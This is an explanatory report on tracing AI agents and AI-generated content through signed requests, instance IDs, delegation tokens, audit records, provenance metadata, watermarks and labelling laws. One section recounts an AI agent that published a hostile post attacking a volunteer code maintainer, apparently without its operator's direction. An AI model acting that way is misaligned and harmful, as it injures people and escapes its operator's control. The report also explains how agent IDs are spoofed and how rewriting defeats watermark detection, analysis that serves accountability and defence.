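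Decentralised identifiers, which the World Wide Web Consortium standardised in 2022, work without a central registry. Each is a string that leads to a document containing public keys, and its type determines where that document is. One type stores it on an ordinary website, where the owner can edit or remove it. Another puts the public key in the identifier itself, so there is nothing to publish, but changing the key means changing the identifier. Other types write to a blockchain, a shared ledger that keeps every past entry. An agent can use a different decentralised identifier with each service. This prevents services from matching their records by identifier, but only if the identifiers do not all appear in one document or under one personal domain.

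| Scheme | What it makes public | What remains after the agent stops |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth key file | A domain and its current public keys | Usually the domain name, in website certificate logs |
| Signature agent card | The deployer's description of the agent, with contacts and keys | Any copies, and old versions if the registry keeps its history |
| Agent Name Service | A name, a version, a certificate and a registration record | The entries in the transparency log |
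| Decentralised identifier on a website | An identifier and its current keys | Usually the domain name, as with a key file |
| Decentralised identifier on a blockchain | An identifier, its keys and each change to them | All of these |

Even the simplest scheme can leave a permanent trace. A Web Bot Auth key file needs a secure website, which needs a certificate, and the companies that issue certificates normally enter them in public logs. Alice can delete her key file, but a record that agent.alice.example existed may remain in the logs forever. This hardly matters for a company's domain, but it gives private individuals a good reason to use a deployer's shared domain instead of their own.

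### Who signs and who checks in 2026

OpenAI signs every web request from its ChatGPT agent. Meta started later, signing some requests from its Muse agent and one of its crawlers from around 12 October 2026 without announcing it, according to Rijo (2026) in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*. The bot-detection company DataDome noticed the signatures and found that few of the requests carried one.

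Signing only some requests has limited value to a website. If a deployer signs every request, the website can treat an unsigned request in the deployer's name as a probable fake. If the deployer signs only a few, as Meta did in October, an unsigned request in Muse's name could be genuine or fake. The website can then verify the signed requests but can't use a missing signature to identify impostors.

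Signed requests are a small part of the web's automated traffic. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining Web Bot Auth* that machines, including crawlers as well as agents, sent 57.4% of requests by September 2026. In the same month, Meunier and Major noted that most web requests carry no signature. Some agents that send unsigned requests work inside the user's own browser, and Loosemore points out that these may look like an ordinary logged-in customer to a service.

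A website can check signatures itself or leave the task to a company that filters its traffic. Meunier and Major list free software for both, including modules for two common web servers and code for Cloudflare's network. A filtering company makes adoption easier because it can check requests for many sites and store each key once. It also sees an agent's visits to all those sites, so if other details connect the visits, using a different identifier at each site does not hide the user from the company.

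Payment networks have adopted the scheme for shopping. In October 2025 Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol, which builds on Web Bot Auth so that shops can recognise agents Visa has approved. Mastercard announced that its Agent Pay programme would also use Web Bot Auth. A card network already knows who is paying, so it can connect a signed request to a customer, which the signature alone cannot do.

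## How can an action be traced to whoever authorised it?

In February 2026 an AI agent published a hostile blog post about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Anyone could see which account had acted, but nobody knew who ran the agent or whether that person had asked for the post. A deployer's signature on a request would not have shown whether the person running the agent had asked for the post.

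### The matplotlib case

The agent used an account called crabby-rathbun on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It offered matplotlib a small speed improvement, and Shambaugh turned it down. Willison (2026) reported on 12 February that the agent responded with a link to a post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. The AI Incident Database quotes the post as attributing his decision to "insecurity, plain and simple".

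GitHub's public records showed what the account had done and when. The code, the attack and a later apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity. Emoji on the account's profile suggested that the agent ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets people run agents on their own machines, but neither the profile nor the records identified a person.

Nobody found the operator, who came forward anonymously about six days after the post. Shambaugh printed their statement on his blog, The Shamblog, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator had given the agent its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine and switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. They said that they had not ordered the post or read it before publication, and that they usually sent the agent only five to ten words, such as "respond how you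 want".

Shambaugh could not verify this, because he had no activity logs beyond those on GitHub. The agent produced posts of about 1,000 words faster than a person could have researched and written them, which suggests that it wrote the attack itself. But the operator could have sent it instructions at any time during the 59 hours, and could have invented the configuration file they released. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the post, and a 5% chance that a person pretended to be an agent.

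An operator who orders an attack is more to blame than one who fails to supervise an agent, but the operator's name alone would not have shown which had happened. To find out, an investigator would have needed the messages between the operator and the agent. If the operator's account is true, each model company held only some of those messages.

Shambaugh also found clues to the operator's location and background, but he kept them to himself because he did not want a witch hunt. A victim needs a way to hold an operator responsible, perhaps through a court or the platform, but that does not require making the operator's name public.

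### An identifier for each instance

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed giving each instance of an AI system its own ID, which it would show to the services it uses. Existing identifiers are too coarse for this. A user account distinguishes one customer's activity from another's, but does not distinguish between two agents working for the same customer. An API key usually identifies a user or device to one service, so other services cannot use it to recognise the same agent.

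The proposed ID contains an identifier and a set of attributes. The first part of the identifier is shared by every instance of the system, and the second is unique to one instance. The travel assistant's identifier might be "assistant-v3:58213". This format resembles an EPC, which combines a product number with a serial number. If the deployer replaces the underlying model, the first part should change too.

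Chan and colleagues suggest that deployers start with three attributes: a description of the system and its test results, a record of past incidents involving it, and the IDs of any instances that started the current instance or were started by it. Including the user's identity would be appropriate only in high-stakes settings, such as when an agent controls critical infrastructure, and perhaps only government authorities should see it.

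The links between instances allow an investigator to work back from an agent that caused harm to the one that started it. But agents are easy to copy, so the deployer has to decide when a copy needs a new ID:

| What the user does | What the deployer should do | How the link can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Reopens a saved conversation | Keep the same ID | The user pastes the old conversation into a new instance |
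| Regenerates a reply and continues both versions | Give each version its own ID, linked to the original | The deployer leaves both versions with one ID |
| Combines several instances into a new one | Give the new instance an ID linked to the others | The user combines them in private software that the deployer cannot see |

A deployer could look for pasted conversations by comparing everything a user types into different instances. Chan and colleagues consider such invasive measures suitable only for high-stakes uses. In ordinary use, the links will therefore help more with accidents and careless misuse than with people who try to break them.

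### Three ways to fake an ID

An ID is useful as evidence only if it belongs to the agent that presented it. Chan and colleagues describe three attacks:

- **Tampering:** an attacker changes the ID on its way to the service. An encrypted connection prevents this.
- **ID spoofing:** an attacker invents an ID and claims that a trusted deployer issued it. The service can detect the forgery if deployers sign their IDs.
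- **Instance spoofing:** an attacker copies a genuine ID and attaches it to a different agent. The signature on the ID is still valid, so the deployer also has to bind the ID to what the agent sends, for example by signing the two together.

If a fraudster copies the ID of a user's travel assistant and books 300 seats with it, an airline that checks only that the deployer signed the ID will blame the wrong user. Chan and colleagues warn that innocent people may lack the money or expertise to challenge such a mistake, and argue that an ID should not be the only evidence in an investigation.

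Even a genuine ID can contain wrong information. By April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document describing the system. An ID that linked to that document would have led to an outdated description, however strong its signature.

### How much would IDs help with scam calls?

Chan and colleagues use a hypothetical telephone scam to show how an investigation would work:

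1. A user tells an agent to make scam calls.
2. The agent starts several others, possibly with different deployers, and gives each one people to call.
3. Each of these agents shows its ID to a telephone service. The ID identifies the deployer and links to the first agent.
4. The telephone service connects the calls and stores each agent's ID with the record of its call.
5. Victims complain to the telephone service, which informs the police.
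6. The police take the IDs to the deployers, with a warrant if they need one to see the logs.
7. The links lead to the first agent, and its deployer's records lead to the user.

Without IDs, the police could ask internet providers to trace the network addresses the agents had connected from, if the telephone service had kept those addresses. Chan and colleagues conservatively estimate that IDs would save time in this case, but would not necessarily allow an investigation that would otherwise be impossible.

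An instance identifier could still save considerable time. Agents that run in a data centre may share its network addresses, so an address might identify only the deployer. The deployer would then have to work out which of its many agents had made a call at 10:42, probably by comparing times in its logs. With an instance identifier, it would know immediately.

A scammer could avoid this by choosing a deployer that does not issue IDs or by running the agents at home. The telephone service could respond by refusing calls from agents without IDs. The matplotlib agent would also have been hard to trace, because its operator ran it without a deployer. Chan and colleagues leave the design of IDs for such agents to future work.

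They recommend limited trials of IDs rather than a general requirement. The best places to start are services through which agents can move large sums of money or contact people. A service might limit how many requests agents without IDs can make, but it should still give them access.

Privacy is one reason for their caution. The times and details in an incident report might reveal the user, even if the identifier does not. If a deployer keeps a list matching IDs to user accounts, hackers can steal it and governments can demand it. Services can also record an ID at each visit, and the records of an instance that runs for months could reveal a lot about its user's preferences. Companies might use that information to rank customers or influence what their agents buy. Chan and colleagues add that if agents with IDs come to deal mainly with one another, users may have little choice but to accept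 these risks.

### What a log shows when an agent borrows a login

An instance identifier distinguishes one agent from another, but it does not show what the user allowed the agent to do. The simplest way to let an agent buy a ticket is to give it the user's password or a logged-in browser. The airline's log will then look as if the user had bought the ticket without an agent.

OAuth, a standard that many websites already use, provides an alternative. It lets people give an application limited access to an account without sharing their password. The application receives a token, a piece of data that it presents with each request. A 2020 extension called Token Exchange lets an agent swap one token for another that identifies both the user and the agent. If user-123 gives agent-42 permission to buy a ticket, the airline's log might differ as follows:

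| Log entry | With the user's login | With a delegation token |
|---|---|---|
| Account holder | user-123 | user-123 |
| Who acted | user-123 | agent-42 |
| Permission | Everything the account allows | Buy one ticket for up to €700 before 11:00 |
| Action | Bought a ticket for €640 | Bought a ticket for €640 |

If the user later denies having bought the ticket, the log with the borrowed login cannot show whether the user, the agent or a thief bought it. The log with the token identifies the agent and the limits on its authority. The airline can also enforce those limits by refusing to sell the agent a ticket for €1,100.

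Someone who steals the token can still make the second log misleading. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) compares many OAuth tokens to cash, because whoever holds one can use it. Deployers can prevent this by binding the token to a secret key, which the agent must prove it holds each time it uses the token.

Two publications from 2025 applied these ideas to AI agents. In January, Tobin South and colleagues proposed three linked credentials in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a delegation token connects the two and sets out what the agent may do. In October, the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a login standard built on OAuth, published *Identity Management for Agentic AI*. The paper criticised letting agents pass as their users and recommended explicit delegation, so that services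 can tell agents from users.

Delegation tokens do not automatically identify which running copy of an agent acted. Flanagan reports that engineers at the IETF's November 2026 meeting discussed how OAuth's application identifiers blur the difference between a piece of software and one running copy of it. If "agent-42" refers to the travel assistant as a product and user-123 had two copies running, the log does not show which one bought the ticket.

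A token also records little of what the user wanted. If it permits the agent to spend €700, the agent can use it to book a flight at five in the morning, even if the user had asked it to avoid that flight. If the user complains, someone has to compare the airline's log with the original instructions to settle the matter.

### Following a chain of agents

The comparison becomes harder when several companies' agents take part. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent. The user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled, and has no way to tell which of the three agents was at fault.

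Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that each party keep its own records, of four types:

- An interaction record contains what the user asked for and approved.
- A delegation record contains the authority that one agent gave another, and its limits.
- An action record contains what happened when an agent used a tool or service.
- An authorisation transition record contains a change in permissions, for example when the user approves a higher price.

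All the records for one task share a trace ID, such as "trace-abc". Each record also refers to the event that led to it, so an auditor can put records from different companies in order.

In the flight example, the interaction record might show that the user asked for the cheapest fare and set a limit of €700. The travel assistant's delegation record contains "economy, at most €700", but the booking agency's contains "any cabin, no limit". The restriction disappeared at the agency, so the user knows where to ask for a refund. No single party's log would have shown this:

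| Party | What it sees | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| User | The request, any questions from the assistant, and the ticket | The request and any approvals |
| Travel assistant | The user's account and instructions, and the agency's reply | The authority it gave the agency's agent |
| Booking agency's agent | Its task and limits, and the identifiers of the user and the assistant | The authority it gave the airline's agent |
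| Airline's agent | The passenger's name, the order, and the identifiers of everyone earlier in the chain | The order and the ticket it issued |

The entries for the booking agency's agent and the airline's agent assume that each party passes on the identifiers of those before it. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that the airline then learns more than it needs to. It can learn how many agents took part, in what order, and roughly how large the task was. It can also use the trace ID to match its records with those of other services that worked on the same trip.

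They suggest several remedies. Before a request leaves the travel company, the company could replace the chain with a meaningless string and keep the key in its own records. An auditor investigating a complaint could ask the company what the string refers to, but the airline could not work it out. Parties could also use a different identifier for each service, or encrypt the trace ID so that only an auditor can read it. Each option protects the user from the airline, but makes an investigation depend more on the travel company keeping its records and handing them over.

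### Where the chain breaks

One company that uses an older login method can break the chain. Sweeney (2026), an engineer who commented on the IETF proposal, asked for guidance on chains in which some steps use cookies, API keys or a company's own session tokens. If the booking agency's agent logs in to the airline with the agency's ordinary password, the airline's records trace the action only to the agency. The agency may know which customer it was acting for, but the airline has no evidence of it.

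The chain can also break when an agent's work reaches the public. Chan and colleagues point out that a social media post may have no room for an ID, so the platform would have to attach it separately, for instance behind an icon. Otherwise the platform would know which agent wrote the post, but the post's readers and targets would not. They add that banks would similarly need to pass an agent's ID to whoever receives its payment.

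Complete records are not enough to trace an action if the party at fault wrote them. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore treat the agent as untrusted. They want a separate service to store its records, and the airline's records to confirm them. A party can also add technical evidence of which software was running, or register a record in a transparency log so that nobody can later deny that the record existed. But registration reduces privacy even if the log contains only a hash, because it reveals that an interaction took place and when.

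They name three problems their design does not solve. A service may refuse to record what happened, all the operators may conspire to falsify their records, or the model behind the agent may have harmful aims. In the last case, good records would help investigators find out what the agent did but would not stop it.

### The IETF's session on auditing

The IETF discussed these problems in November 2026 at its AUDIT session, a "birds of a feather" meeting, which the IETF (2026) describes as an initial discussion of a topic. In the request that the IETF had first declined, Kühlewind, an engineer at Ericsson, argued that logs, tracing systems and authorisation standards each recorded part of what happened, but that nobody could reliably combine them across companies.

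A draft by Kühlewind and Birkholz explains why the difference between logging and auditing matters. An ordinary log may contain the entry "payment executed", which shows that money moved but not who approved it or on whose instructions. An audit has to connect the payment to the user's request and to every delegation in between. It also has to convince an outsider, which a company cannot do with records that it alone controls.

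Three speakers presented use cases. Jonathan Rosenberg's was about individual users, such as the traveller with the wrong ticket. Warren Kumari's was about businesses setting up cloud computing services, where an agent's mistake could affect a whole company. Nick Steele's was about auditing audio and text, which raises the privacy problem most directly because the evidence may include a person's own words. For such material, Kühlewind and Birkholz want the public log to hold only a hash, with the conversation itself stored where access is restricted.

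The session could not turn the proposal into a standard. Its rules excluded presentations of proposed solutions, and most of the discussion time was for the scope and charter of a possible working group, since a group needs an approved charter before it can start work. The architecture is still an individual proposal, and its designers call its sample field names placeholders.

Engineers also disagree about how much new technology the problem requires. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) aim to apply or extend existing standards without defining new protocols. Kühlewind and Birkholz also build on OAuth and other existing standards, but they argue that companies need common record formats and a way to pass the trace ID along. Their case is strongest for chains that cross company boundaries, because a valid token at each step does not show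 how the steps are connected.

Many competing designs exist. In June 2026, a participant in the IETF's OAuth group used Claude to count proposals on agents and delegation from the previous six months and found 32, according to minutes from the IETF (2026). Seven of them dealt with the mechanics of delegation. If the travel company and the booking agency adopt different designs, an auditor may be unable to match their records, even if both keep them carefully.

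## What do provenance tags reveal about the maker?

An agent's logs stay with the companies that keep them, but the pictures and text it produces can end up anywhere. A provenance tag is information about how a text, image, sound or video came to exist, and it travels with the item, either inside it or attached to it.

Suppose that a council employee asks an AI assistant for a realistic picture of the mayor asleep on a pile of unpaid bills, and posts it under a pseudonym. The picture's tag could contain any of three claims:

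- An AI system made the picture.
- A particular system made it, such as version 3 of one company's image generator.
- A particular account, such as number 58213, asked for it.

A viewer who might mistake the picture for a photograph needs only the first claim. The second shows which company to complain to, but doesn't distinguish the employee from anyone else who uses that company's system. The third leads to one person. Labeling the picture doesn't require it, but signed metadata and watermarks, the two main tagging techniques, can both carry it.

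### How signed metadata works

Metadata is descriptive information stored with a file, such as the date of a photograph. Anyone can edit ordinary metadata. The main standard for protecting it with a signature comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which draws on projects at Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the standard's basic unit, the manifest, as a set of signed statements about a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. The image generator would build one for the picture of the mayor as follows:

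1. It writes each statement, called an assertion, as a separate block of data. One assertion might record that generative AI created the picture.
2. It calculates a hash of the picture, which will no longer match if anyone alters the pixels.
3. It lists the hashes of the picture and of all the assertions in a single record, called the claim.
4. It signs the claim and adds a certificate that identifies the signer.
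5. It stores all of this inside the picture file.

To check the picture, a program recalculates the hashes, compares them with those in the claim and verifies the signature. It also checks whether the certificate's issuer is on a list of trusted issuers. The picture's hash will not match if someone has repainted the mayor's face, nor will the assertion's hash if someone has changed "generative AI" to "camera".

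Software can leave parts of a file out of the hash, and *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out that the standard gives no assurance about those parts, which may include other metadata. A valid manifest also does not prove that a picture is truthful, since a camera can correctly sign a photograph of a staged scene. According to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), whether to believe the picture depends on how far the viewer trusts the signer.

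### Which fields can name a person

The manifest of an AI-generated picture need not contain anything about the user, because the company that runs the generator can sign with its own certificate. Photographs carry more risk, since the signer may be the photographer. Several parts of a manifest can identify someone:

| Part of the manifest | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Signing certificate | The name of the signer, which may be a company, a small newspaper or one person |
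| Camera metadata | The model and serial number, and the time and place |
| Statement of authorship | A name or an account |
| Edit history | The programs used, and the manifests of earlier files that went into this one |
| Thumbnails | An earlier version of the picture, perhaps with a face that someone later cropped out |

Like the number in a tagged coat, a camera's serial number can link an anonymous picture of a protest to a signed wedding photograph.

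The standard lets people remove such details later, which it calls redaction. A newspaper might redact the location from a source's photograph before publishing it. The original signature stays valid because it covers the list of hashes, not the assertions. C2PA advises that software record the redaction in a new manifest, so a reader can see that something is missing. According to C2PA's guidance for implementers, an "update manifest" can do this without changing the picture. Software can also encrypt an assertion, for example to hide which device took a photograph.

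Redaction removes an assertion but leaves its hash in the claim, along with the certificate of whoever signed the earlier manifest. As with hashed email addresses, someone with a list of likely names could test them against the hash and find the match, unless the software had mixed in random data first. Redaction also cannot affect copies people have already downloaded.

### How programs detect a watermark

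A watermark is a pattern in the content itself, in the colours of pixels or the choice of words, so it remains when an app discards the file's metadata. People cannot see the pattern, but a program with the right key can detect it.

Text watermarks are the clearest example of how detection works. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme in which a secret key and the preceding token divide all possible next tokens into a "green" list and a "red" list. The model slightly favours green tokens. A detector with the key recreates the lists and counts the green tokens in a text.

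Suppose that the lists are equally long and the text has 200 tokens. A person who knows nothing of the lists will use about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7. If the watermark raises the green share to 70%, the model's text will contain about 140. Someone then rewrites some sentences, which brings the share down to 60%, or about 120. The detector's operator has to decide how many green tokens count as a watermark:

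| Green tokens required | Human texts wrongly flagged | Unedited AI texts detected | Rewritten AI texts detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115 of 200 | 2% | More than 99.9% | 79% |
| 129 of 200 | 0.0025% | 96% | 11% |

A detector that checked a million human texts would wrongly flag about 20,000 with the lower threshold and about 25 with the higher one, but the higher threshold would miss most of the rewritten AI texts. Longer texts make the choice easier. At 1,000 tokens, a detector with the stricter false positive rate would still catch about 99% of texts with a green share of 60%. These figures assume that each token is an independent draw, so a text that repeats phrases could produce more false positives.

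The European Union's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) reflects this problem. It exempts texts shorter than 200 tokens from watermarking. It also lets companies reserve their text detectors for verified experts, such as fact-checkers and regulators, because the results may mislead other people.

### Twenty bits to name an account

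The text watermark above is either detected or not. Other watermarks carry a string of bits that the detector reads back. One bit is enough to mark a picture as AI-generated, and 8 bits can distinguish 256 systems or versions. Twenty bits have 1,048,576 possible combinations, enough to give each of a million accounts its own. In *The Stable Signature*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) hid 48 bits in each generated image. A company that used such a watermark as a label could include an account number without making the watermark longer.

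People outside the company might never find out whether a watermark identifies the user. The watermark is invisible by design, and a public detector can show that the company's system made a picture without revealing the rest of the message. Similarly, the yellow dots from colour printers meant nothing to anyone without the code. Even a yes-or-no watermark can identify users if the company gives each account a different key and later tries all the keys on a picture.

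A watermark is less reliable as a trace than as a label. Editing damages some of the bits, so a detector has to tolerate errors. Suppose it accepts a 48-bit message with up to 7 wrong bits. The chance that an unmarked picture matches one message is then about 3 in 10 million, which is low enough for a label. But if the detector compares the picture with the messages of a million accounts, the chance of at least one match is about 27%. After a match, the company would blame a user who had nothing to do with the picture. Accepting no more than 3 wrong bits reduces the chance of a false match to about 1 in 15,000, but less editing would then hide the real user.

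Some researchers want watermarks to identify users. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) proposes "embedding user-identifying information directly into generated content" so that investigators can trace misused content. Some victims would have good reason to welcome this. In February 2024, fake nude images of 16 eighth-grade pupils circulated at a California middle school, according to *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for the state's legislators. A "made with AI" label does little for those pupils, who need someone to find out who made the images.

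But the people most likely to make such images can avoid the trace by running free software on their own computers, and the makers of "nudification" apps have little reason to add one. A watermark with account numbers would mostly record people who use mainstream services for ordinary purposes. Investigators can also often use social media platforms' records of the accounts that posted the images. The committee cites a 2024 survey about fake images at schools in which the images spread through social media in over 60% of cases.

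A company may also be able to find a user from a tag that contains no account number. An image generator that makes 10 million pictures a day makes about 116 a second. A tag that records the time to the second would narrow the search to about 116 requests in the company's logs, and probably only one of them mentions a mayor. If the company has deleted its logs, the time won't help it find the user, so how long companies keep logs can matter as much as what they put in the tag.

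### What happens to tags after people share a file

Signed metadata often disappears before anyone sees it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file remove it. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video that carried C2PA metadata to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look. The same month Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported a larger test in which platforms correctly labelled only about 30% of 516 posts containing AI-generated content. Both tests took place before the European and Californian rules applied, so platforms may do better now.

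Watermarks survive ordinary editing better. Fernandez and colleagues cropped generated images to a tenth of their area and still identified more than 90% of them, with fewer than one false positive in a million. Watermarks are less likely to survive AI editing, because the editing model redraws parts of the picture. *Editing Away the Evidence* (2026) recommends stress-testing any watermark with such edits and combining watermarks with signed metadata. The European code calls for companies to test their marks against compression, cropping, screenshots, translation, and printing followed by scanning, but sets no minimum score.

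When people see a label, it changes their beliefs more than their behavior. In *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans misleading AI-generated images in two experiments. Every label they tested made people less likely to believe the claim that came with the image, but labels that mentioned only the use of AI had little effect on whether people said they would engage with the post.

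In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They told some participants that an AI had written the message, others that a human expert had, and a third group nothing. The messages shifted opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the label made no significant difference, although nearly 95% of those who saw one believed it. This doesn't necessarily mean the labels failed, since the quality of an argument doesn't depend on whether a machine wrote it.

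In user tests for the European code, people noticed and understood a label's icon much better if it included a word such as "modified", according to the law firm Freshfields in *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026).

Labels can also mislead people about unlabelled content. Josh Becker, the state senator behind California's law, warned that visible labels imply that content without them is authentic. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that because anyone can remove signed metadata, checkers have to treat a missing tag as suspicious to discourage removal. That is fair only if genuine photographs have tags too. A scheme for marking AI content would then put pressure on photographers to tag their work even if they have never used AI.

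### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that machines can detect it. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December 2026 for those already on the market. Companies that break it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Article 50 also includes a separate duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI.

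The code of practice is a voluntary way to comply. The European Commission (2026) reports that 266 organisations had signed it by 18 November 2026, and that 103 of them had signed the part for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under the code, most content should carry both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. For plain text, which cannot hold metadata, a watermark is enough. The code does not name C2PA, but IPTC (2026), which maintains metadata standards for the news industry, says no other technology fits the code's description of signed metadata.

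Bontcheva and colleagues keep users' identities out of the marks by default. They encourage companies to add the name of the AI system, the company and the time, but not "privacy-sensitive" information. If it is strictly necessary, or a user asks for it, companies should preferably store it in a separate field. Companies may also log what their systems produce to recognise it later, but the logs must not include prompts. Users must have control over the logs, and companies must respect the protection of journalists' sources. When someone uploads a file to a detector, the company must delete it immediately after the check.

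The Act does not require social platforms that merely pass on other people's content to keep the marks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) only "strongly encouraged" them to do so.

California's AI Transparency Act has applied since August 2026, and legislators amended it on 30 September. It covers images, video and audio but not text. According to the text published by CalMatters (2026), a hidden disclosure must give the provider's name, the system and its version, the date and time, whether the system created or altered the content, and "a unique identifier". It must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible.

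The Act does not specify what the identifier has to identify. If a company gives every picture a new random number and keeps no record of who requested the picture, the number reveals nothing about the user. If the company stores the number with the user's account, it can look up who requested any picture. If it puts the same number on all of an account's pictures, strangers could also link those pictures to each other.

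California protects users mainly by limiting what the provider's free checking tool displays. The tool may show personal information only if the person concerned has expressly agreed to include it in the file. Before they agree, the provider must warn them that they cannot retract the information from copies already in circulation. The original Act had a category called "personal provenance data", which included unique device or service information that someone could reasonably associate with a user. An amendment replaced that category with the general definition of personal information in California's privacy law.

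Starting in January 2027, a 2025 amendment will also require large platforms in California to detect standard provenance data and show it to users, as CalMatters describes in *AB 853* (2025). TechInformed reports that the duties for camera and phone makers begin a year later. The law will then extend to photographs that involve no AI.

China's labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require visible or audible labels on content that could mislead people, and hidden labels in the metadata of generated files. The hidden label records the provider's name or code, a number for the item, and the fact that the content is synthetic. When someone uploads a file, platforms must check for this label and add their own name or code and another number.

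Neither number has to identify a person, but both lead to companies that may be able to identify one. Chinese law requires online services to verify the identities of people who post, so a platform can connect its number to a verified account. A provider may also supply content without a visible label if a user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the provider must then record who received the content and keep that record for at least six months.

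| Rules | What the tag must contain | Is the user's identity in the tag? | How someone could still find the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | That AI made or altered the content | Not required; the code allows it if strictly necessary or at the user's request | Through any logs the provider keeps |
| California | Provider, system, version, time, unique identifier, and whether AI created or altered the content | Not required; the checking tool may show it only with consent | Through the identifier, if the provider links it to an account |
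| China | That the content is synthetic, the provider, and a content number | Not required | Through the provider's records or the platform's verified accounts |

### The dispute over identity

The human rights organisation WITNESS, which helps people film abuses, raised the main objections before C2PA existed. *Ticks or It Didn't Happen* (2019) warned that tools for proving where a video came from could also expose the person who filmed it, and that viewers might not believe people who left the proof out for their own safety. Someone who films police violence, for example, may need viewers to trust the video without the police learning who took it. If news organisations and platforms come to expect a signed name, that person will have to choose between safety and being believed.

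C2PA replies that its standard does not require anyone to make this choice. Its *Due Diligence Actions* lists anonymous signing, pseudonymous signing and redaction among the available protections, and states that "no sensitive information is required in C2PA workflows". This is correct, and the European code shows that a law can call for signed metadata but not names.

Critics worry about what other people will demand once the field for a name exists. In version 1.0 of its specification, C2PA wrote that creators and publishers "always have control" over provenance. In version 2.2, *Content Credentials*, it only "strongly encouraged" implementers to give them that control. The newer wording is more accurate, because C2PA cannot stop an employer or a government from insisting on a signed name. It also shows how much the protection depends on whoever builds the software.

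Pseudonymous signing does not fully solve the problem either, because a lasting pseudonym links all of a photographer's pictures. Google's Pixel 10 phones, which went on sale in 2025, avoid this by signing each photograph with a different key and certificate. Each signature shows that a genuine Pixel camera took the picture, but the signatures don't show whether two pictures came from the same phone.

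## What can a kill switch do?

RFID tags and AI agents can both have a "kill switch", but the two switches do different jobs. An RFID kill switch disables an identifier to protect the person carrying it. Disabling the tag in a coat, for example, leaves the coat intact but prevents anyone from using the tag to follow its owner. An agent's kill switch stops the agent itself, to protect other people from what it is doing. Someone first has to work out which agent is causing the trouble, so stopping an agent usually depends on having the kind of identifier that an RFID kill switch disables.

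### How a shop kills a tag

Long before RFID, shops attached simpler radio tags to goods to catch thieves, and cashiers deactivated them at the till. *RFID Privacy* (Juels, 2005) presents the kill command as an extension of this practice. The designers of the EPC wanted to let shops sell tagged goods without exposing buyers to tracking. They also had to keep tags cheap, and a tag can stop responding without encryption, which would have added to its price. EPCglobal left encryption out of its second-generation standard for that reason, according to Internet News' *Next-Gen RFID Standard Ratified*.

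The kill command requires a password, because otherwise anyone with a reader could disable the tags on a shop's stock. First-generation tags had 8-bit passwords, which allow only 256 possibilities, but the 32-bit passwords on second-generation tags allow about 4.3 billion. At 100 guesses a second, trying all of those on one tag would take about 16 months.

The current standard, GS1's *EPC® Radio-Frequency Identity Generation-2 UHF RFID Standard* (2026), sets out the procedure:

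1. The tag sends the reader a random 16-bit number.
2. The reader combines this number with the first half of the password and sends the result.
3. The tag sends a new random number, and the reader uses it to send the second half in the same way.
4. If the password is correct, the tag reports success and then never responds again. If it is wrong, the tag may refuse further attempts for a while.

The random numbers hide the password from eavesdroppers who can hear the reader but not the tag's reply. A reader's signal is much stronger than a tag's, and Juels thought someone might pick it up from kilometres away.

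The password on a new tag is zero unless someone changes it, and a tag with a zero password ignores the kill command. A shop can therefore kill a tag only if somebody earlier in the supply chain has set a password and passed it on.

### Why the kill command did not settle the dispute

The main objection to killing tags was that buyers might want them to keep working. A live tag could let a customer return a jumper without a receipt, help a recycling plant sort plastics, or let a medicine cabinet check that a patient had taken the right pills. In RFID Journal's *A Bit of Privacy* (2005), Juels argued that killing every tag at the till would also prevent uses that nobody had thought of yet.

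This objection was weaker than it seemed in 2005. Juels expected people to want live tags so that washing machines could recognise delicate clothes and fridges could write shopping lists, but such appliances have not become common. If a jumper's tag were killed today, most buyers would mainly lose an easier return.

The objection is much stronger for things that people borrow or use repeatedly. A library needs the tag in a book to work for as long as it lends the book, and a door pass with a dead tag doesn't open the door. The kill command therefore cannot protect the people who carry these items. They need a tag that works only for the library or the employer.

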